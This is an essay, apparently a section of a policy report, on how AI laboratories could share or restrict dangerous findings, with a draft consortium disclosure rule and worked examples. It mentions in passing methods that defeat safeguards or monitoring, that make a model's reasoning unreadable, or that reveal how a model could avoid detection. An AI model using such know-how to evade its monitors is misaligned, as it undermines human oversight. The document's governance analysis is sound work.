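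When more colleagues finally read the material, they raised many new considerations and perspectives. The METR author doesn't list them or say whether they would have changed the conclusions. METR states that, except where noted in the report, the redactions removed nothing important to its findings. Both accounts can be true. Readers of the final report missed few relevant facts, but the people who wrote it worked for months without colleagues who might have interpreted those facts differently. Those months could have mattered if a serious danger had been developing.

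By the leak formula, at one leak per thousand people a year, admitting twenty more colleagues for three months would have added about half a percentage point to the risk. That seems worth accepting for evidence about how models behave. It seems harder to justify for training methods, particularly since METR was holding the secrets of four competitors at once, and a company might refuse to take part if too many people could read its answers. It is sensible to set the size of the group separately for each kind of material, because using one small group for everything would restrict test results as tightly as training methods, when only the training methods need that protection.

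### A ladder of disclosure

Safety researchers face the same choice when they publish. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, July 2026) proposes four levels for deciding how much to release.

| Level | What the researchers release |
|---|---|
| L0, public | Code, data where the law allows, tests and overall results |
| L1, public with redactions | The same, without dangerous prompts, weights or details of attacks, and with a recorded reason |
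| L2, controlled access | Sensitive material, to vetted outsiders who repeat or attack the work |
| L3, delayed release | At first only the fact that something is being withheld, and why; the material follows when the risk falls or defences exist |

The ladder depends on a distinction between evidence and capability. Navaie compares it with medicine, where drug companies publish the plans and side effects of their trials but not how they manufacture the drug. An AI laboratory could similarly publish how it tested a model's safety but keep the training recipe secret. The comparison is weaker when the recipe itself is the source of the danger, as with a method that makes a model's reasoning unreadable. Outsiders would then need L2 access to the recipe.

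At least three people would decide on each restriction: the lead researcher, an independent safety reviewer and an outside expert. They would have to write down who might misuse the material, how likely and how bad that would be, whether redaction would be enough, which level applies and when they will review the restriction. A public log would list their names and the kinds of material they had withheld. Anyone could object to a decision, and a second committee with at least half new members would then review it.

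Naming the reviewers and fixing a date are improvements on secrecy orders, which officials renew almost automatically. However, a challenger still has to argue against a restriction without seeing what it covers, and the log reveals that a secret exists. The log would disclose less than Google's exact qubit counts did, but an entry from a leading laboratory that read "training method, withheld" would still give rivals a lot of information.

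Level L2 also needs people with the time and money to do the checking, since vetted access achieves little if no one can use it. In a pilot of ten alignment papers, Navaie found none that cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its main claim. The sample is tiny, and only one person coded it.

### Who chooses the trusted?

Any such arrangement gives someone the power to choose who gets access, and outsiders have complained about how companies use that power. When Glasswing began, Tech Jacks Solutions objected that nobody could judge whether the selection was fair because Anthropic had not published its criteria, and that security teams outside the group had no stated way to join. The launch partners included Amazon and Google, both large investors in Anthropic. Both also run much of the world's software and would belong on almost any list of partners.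 Without published criteria, outsiders could not tell whether the investments, the software, or both had influenced their selection.

The 2026 schemes for biology raise a similar suspicion. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* is for "select institutions" that already have service agreements with the company, so a laboratory must be a customer to qualify. OpenAI also asks applicants in biology to prove their affiliation and to show that the research fits their institution's mission. This test is reasonable for a university, but a capable scientist who works alone would find it difficult to pass.

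The companies' best reply is that they have replaced personal judgement with rules. OpenAI presents its identity checks as a way to avoid arbitrary gatekeeping. Anthropic now publishes the requirements for each tier, accepts individuals in the lowest tier and lets rejected applicants try again after seven days. In an earlier version of its guidance, Anthropic admitted that it expected to turn down some eligible people by mistake. Carter and Butchello want transparent, consistently applied criteria, so that scientists in unusual circumstances can still qualify.

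Published rules answer much of the complaint about Glasswing, but they don't make access equal. A small testing firm without an established credential needs a business registration at least a year old, two certified testers and recent evidence of its work. A hospital network in a poor country may have none of the security controls required for the higher tiers. Some of this is unavoidable, because a thief could easily get in through a defender with weak security. Giving those organisations finished repairs, without direct access to the model, would help them more than lowering the standard.

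The second complaint is that trusted people make weaker critics. Anthropic may narrow or withdraw access at its "sole discretion" if it sees activity that breaks its policies. An evaluator who depends on a company's goodwill for the next assessment has a reason to soften criticism in this one, and outside critics lack the evidence to be specific. METR's report partly answers this complaint, because METR reached an uncomfortable conclusion about four companies that had given it access. But the companies had chosen to take part and controlled the redactions.

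Charnock and colleagues argue that deeper access makes evaluators more independent, because they can check a company's claims instead of relying on its summaries. The METR author hopes for more "embedded" assessments, in which evaluators work inside a company. Either arrangement would give critics better evidence, but not a right to stay if the company dislikes what they find. As long as access is voluntary, only a law or a binding contract could give them that right.

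## How could one consortium rule require disclosure and still contain danger?

The charter of the twenty laboratories requires members to tell every other member about any breakthrough. A workable rule would have members report a dangerous finding quickly to a few people, and would use a separate procedure to decide who else may learn of it. Much would then depend on who makes that decision.

### Why no single member should decide

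Suppose five members know a dangerous method that should not be published, and each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging publication safe. If any of them may publish alone, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. If all twenty laboratories knew the method, it would be 88%. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, call this the unilateralist's curse. The most optimistic member decides for everyone, although nobody in their model is selfish or biased, and a larger group is more likely to include someone who is badly wrong.

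One of their examples is the physicist Joseph Rotblat, who realised in 1939 that uranium might sustain an explosive chain reaction and at first vowed to tell nobody. When war broke out, he feared a German bomb and confided in colleagues, which started Britain's atomic project. He later concluded that he had overestimated the German threat.

Giving every member a veto produces the opposite failure. If publication would be safe and useful, and each of five members has a 10% chance of wrongly thinking it dangerous, there is a 41% chance that at least one will block it. Euratom's practice of applying the highest secrecy grade that any state requests has this flaw. Voting rules between these extremes do much better.

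| Votes needed to release, out of five | Dangerous finding wrongly released | Safe finding wrongly withheld |
|---|---|---|
| One | 41% | 0.001% |
| Three | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| Four | 0.05% | 8% |
| Five | 0.001% | 41% |

These figures assume that people make mistakes independently and rarely. The American biosecurity board split 12 to 6 over Fouchier's influenza paper, so experts may be wrong much more often than 10% of the time. If each is wrong a third of the time, a majority of five is wrong 21% of the time. Voting also helps little if all five rely on the same misleading test.

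*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a reply to Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg's paper, points out that they concede history may not support them. They discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers although most colleagues with access presumably thought it wrong. They answer that people may remember the successes of lone dissenters better than the failures. A consortium could partly meet the objection by letting any employee bypass the laboratory and report to an outside coordinator, though this would not satisfy someone who also distrusted the coordinator.

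### A draft rule

The rule below is an invented illustration, like the laboratories themselves, and its numbers are only starting points.

| Clause | Draft text |
|---|---|
| 1. Trigger | A member reports a finding if it has good reason to believe that the finding cuts the compute needed for a capability at least fivefold, counting the member's other gains of the past year; that a model without its safeguards gives serious help with mass-casualty weapons or attacks on critical systems; or that a method defeats safeguards or monitoring. Members share everything else with one another at once. |
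| 2. Deadline | The member sends a one-page notice within 24 hours and opens its evidence to inspection within seven days. Until the panel decides, it tells nobody else and stops extending the work. It may withdraw a mistaken notice without penalty. |
| 3. First recipient | The notice goes to a coordinator with no stake in any member. It leaves out the method, which the coordinator's staff read at the laboratory. |
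| 4. Classification | A panel of five outside experts decides within another 14 days who may receive what. |
| 5. Disagreement | Release to all members takes four votes. With fewer, the finding stays restricted. |
| 6. Tiers | The panel may see everything. Governments and other defenders get the evidence they need to act. Members get the result in general terms and, where possible, the benefits of a method without the method itself. The public gets a yearly count of restricted findings. |
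| 7. Expiry | A restriction lapses after six months unless three of five new experts vote to renew it. |
| 8. Appeal | Any member may appeal to a second panel, where an advocate who has seen the finding argues for release. |
| 9. Withdrawal and breach | A member that leaves must keep the secrets it has learned and report what it found before leaving. A member that hides or leaks a finding loses its deposit and its access to shared computing. |

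If efficiency normally improves threefold a year, the trigger would not require a laboratory that keeps pace to report its gains. The main alternative, reporting everything, would spare companies the legal guesswork that surrounded the Hugging Face intrusion, but it would overwhelm the coordinator with harmless reports and give thieves one place to look for every member's research.

Existing promises are much weaker. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer that "aims" to inform governments if a model reaches a critical capability level and poses an "unmitigated and material risk" to public safety. The evaluation gives this half marks because the language is vague. A company that trusted its own safeguards could conclude that it had nothing to report, so the draft's test is what a model can do without them.

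The consortium could copy New York's 72-hour deadline or California's 15-day one. A longer deadline would give researchers more time to check their results, since some apparent breakthroughs will surely turn out to be errors. But the number of people who know a secret can grow quickly in two weeks, and a mistaken one-page notice does very little harm.

Members could instead report to a government, which has legal powers that a private coordinator lacks. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes giving details of training only to government bodies, which should be secure, technically competent, independent and able to act. These are good criteria, but laboratories in several countries would struggle to agree on one government, and each additional government that receives the details is another place they could leak. *Open Problems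 in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports that participants in a workshop of 22 experts wanted a trusted body outside both government and industry, modelled on NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, because companies are reluctant to share data directly with regulators.

According to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*, the three companies hope to launch a standards body without government oversight by early 2027. If that body also received the required disclosures, it would depend on the companies making them. Participants in Jackson and colleagues' study warned against letting one organisation both serve a developer and audit it.

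A third possibility is to tell the public first. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* generally favours public disclosure, so that outside experts can study how far companies have automated their research. That makes sense for trends, but publishing a notice about a dangerous method would defeat its purpose.

The draft has outsiders classify each finding. The discovering laboratory understands the work best and could classify it without sharing the secret, but it also has the most to gain from a convenient answer. The outsiders can inspect the laboratory because written questions would not be enough. Planned Obsolescence recounts how a friend compared METR's questionnaires to checking a building's security without blueprints, by asking, "Are you aware of any doors that might be unlocked?" Under outside classification, American university members would probably lose their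 research exemption from export controls.

A simple majority is the obvious alternative to the four-vote rule, and in Bostrom and colleagues' model it did nearly as well as a decision-maker who knew the truth. The draft accepts more wrongful secrecy because members can release a secret later but cannot undo a release. The expiry clause corrects most of these mistakes. At the 10% error rate, two panels in a row would wrongly restrict a safe finding less than 0.1% of the time.

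Letting secrecy expire unless renewed also carries a risk, because each renewal vote has a 0.9% chance of wrongly releasing a dangerous finding, which adds up to about 8% over ten votes. This favors keeping a finding secret until somebody shows that the danger has passed, particularly for a training method that nobody can patch. But officials rarely lift invention secrecy orders, and other laboratories will probably rediscover most AI methods well before ten renewals.

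Appeals could go to a court, which would be more independent than a second panel and could enforce its decision. But judges and lawyers would have to learn the secret, and the twenty laboratories have no court in common. Cautious laboratories would be more willing to join if they could withdraw without lasting duties, but withdrawing would then be the easiest way to exploit a restricted finding.

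### Which information can members share widely?

The best-developed proposals for the tiers concern AI safety institutes (AISIs), the government bodies that test advanced models. *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (Thurnherr, 2025) considers what the British and American institutes should tell an international network of these institutes. They would first ask whether sharing the information would be useful. If so, they would ask whether it may be proprietary, and whether it could advance AI capabilities or endanger national security if it leaked.

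| Thurnherr's category | Examples | Share with the network? |
|---|---|---|
| "No brainers" | Standards for testing and risk management, definitions of an AI incident, testing software, lessons about running an institute | By default |
| "Gray area" | Early safety research, forecasts, detailed test methods, test results after a model's release | Case by case |
| "High trust" | Test results before release, access to unreleased models, reports of cyber incidents at AI companies, weights and algorithmic secrets | Not by default, but perhaps with close allies |

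Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, reach similar conclusions about countries such as the United States and China. They think rivals can cooperate most easily on common protocols and ways to verify claims about AI. Joint testing is riskier, because testing whether a model can help someone with biological weapons can expose sensitive security information. Verification has risks too, since a partner could hide a weakness in the tools and later use it to fake compliance. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing the tools in the open and paying people who find flaws. IFP, an American think tank, likewise recommends that national AI institutes work together on verification and guidelines for automated AI research.

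These categories would save the coordinator a lot of work, because the panel would not have to approve things such as the definition of an incident. They would help less in an emergency, because Thurnherr's default would keep a test result from the network until the model's release, even if the result showed a danger that other countries needed to prepare for. Under the draft, the panel can warn defenders at once and keep the rest of the result restricted.

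Kolt and colleagues favour more openness among companies. They would let developers and independent experts see evidence of dangerous capabilities, but would share training methods only with governments. They admit these categories overlap, because a technique for making a model safer may reveal how to make it more capable.

### How members could abuse the rule

A laboratory might hide a valuable breakthrough, so the consortium could offer credit for reporting it. Members would deposit a digital fingerprint of each discovery with the coordinator, much as Google published the hash of its quantum circuit, and could later prove they had found it first. They could also earn fees when others benefited from the discovery. Credit matters to researchers, but a company may value a secret lead much more, so the coordinator would also have to inspect computing records. It should keep those records from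 the other members. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) warns that companies might race if they saw a competitor suddenly give more compute to its internal AI research.

The opposite abuse is to report an ordinary trade secret as a hazard so that the panel excuses the laboratory from sharing it. The main defence is to have outsiders classify the findings, and a laboratory that repeatedly made such claims could be required to pay for the reviews. But the people who understand a training method best often work for a competitor or hope to, and a panel that excludes them may be easy to fool. A contributor to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), a survey of competition experts, notes that industries have often used safety to justify standards that restrict competition.

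Most of those experts opposed a special antitrust exemption for AI safety but welcomed guidance, such as a letter from the Department of Justice on a proposed arrangement. According to Just Security, such letters often take months. That is too slow for an urgent finding, but the consortium could request a letter about its standing rule in advance.

Laboratories might also avoid work they would have to report. Kolt and colleagues warn that a duty to disclose test results could deter developers from testing rigorously. The consortium could make a minimum set of tests compulsory, and legislators could protect companies from lawsuits based on what they report. This protection should cover only the report, not the conduct it describes, or a careless company could escape liability by reporting what it did. But compulsory tests would find only the dangers that somebody had thought to test for. A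 consortium that fears methods for tenfold efficiency gains may welcome it if laboratories avoid searching for them.

The proposed antitrust safe harbour would cover a notice to the coordinator more easily than the charter's general duty, because the coordinator has no products that the information could improve. The U.S. House's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*, which Representative Bob Latta proposed in June, requires companies that exchange information to do so "exclusively" for AI security. According to PolicyRisk, the Attorney General could still ask a court to stop an exchange under the Senate version.

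Finally, a laboratory might join only to learn what other members know. Kolt and colleagues propose that developers receive information only if they contribute it, and that they pay a deposit on joining, which is returned in instalments if they take part in good faith. But a member could contribute only trivial reports, and a state-backed laboratory might willingly forfeit its deposit to get the tenfold method. Expiry dates make this worse, because a patient member will eventually receive whatever the panels release. The surest protection is to give new members very little restricted material in their first years, though this gives honest laboratories less reason to join.

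### Three findings under the rule

**The tenfold method** is clearly above the fivefold threshold, so the laboratory sends its notice within a day. The panel reads the method on site and almost certainly restricts it.

The panel then has to judge how freely the laboratory may use the method. If it forbids any use, the laboratory loses its breakthrough by disclosing it, and the next discoverer may keep quiet. If it permits unrestricted use, the laboratory gets the private lead that the charter's drafters wanted to prevent. A reasonable compromise would let the laboratory train models with the method if it supplied them to all members on equal terms, and would limit the size of the training runs so that the saving was not simply used to build much stronger models.

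The panel must also decide how much to tell the other members. Even describing the result "in general terms" would give them a reason to search for the method. But the panel probably can't stay silent for long, because members who depend on the laboratory's cheap models will want to know why the models are cheap.

The field would probably catch up in about two years, after three or four renewal votes. The coordinator might learn sooner that secrecy was failing. If two more laboratories reported the same method within a few months, the panel would have good evidence that covert projects could find it too, and much less reason to keep it from members.

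**Help with a biological weapon.** Suppose novices using an unreleased model plan the production of a pathogen far better than novices without it. The laboratory must report this, and the panel can quickly separate the warning from the details. Governments learn what the model can do and which precautions might work. Companies that make DNA to order learn what to screen for. Other members learn that a model of this kind has become dangerous, so they can test their own. The prompts and answers stay at the laboratory, except any that a defender needs.

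The panel would be stricter here than Kolt and colleagues, whose list of biological information for other developers includes details of how testers adapted the model. Such details could show a malicious reader how to get the same help, which is why Thurnherr puts detailed test methods in the "gray area."

Defining "serious" help is harder, since a small study of novices may be weak evidence about trained biologists. Choosing which governments to warn is harder still, because a pathogen could threaten every country, but one of them might have a weapons programme that would benefit from the details. The panel could warn all of them in general terms and send the technical evidence only to those that can use it for defence and keep it secure. The members would also need a separate rule on whether the laboratory may release the model, since the disclosure rule would not cover that.

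**A technique that makes models easier to monitor.** A researcher finds a way to make a model's written reasoning a more reliable guide to what it will do. No part of the trigger applies, so the laboratory shares the technique with every member at once, and may publish it. The United States did something similar with a much more hostile rival in the early 1960s, when it gave the Soviet Union basic designs for locks that prevent the unauthorised detonation of a nuclear weapon. Bucknall and colleagues note that the early locks were simple enough to explain without revealing sensitive facts about the weapons.

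The answer is less clear if the technique also improves performance. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's ratings to teach a model how to behave and makes it both safer and more useful. If the monitoring technique also cut the compute needed for some task to a fifth, the laboratory would have to report it. The panel could then ask how much the technique would help a developer that ignored the monitoring and wanted only the efficiency. If it would help very little, release would be easy to justify.

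Members could still keep some details of their monitoring systems private, such as the exact behaviour that triggers an alarm. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* recommends that developers provide scores for how well people can monitor their models, but notes that describing the monitoring itself can create security problems. A laboratory could share the technique and its scores without telling an intruder, or a model, exactly how to avoid detection.
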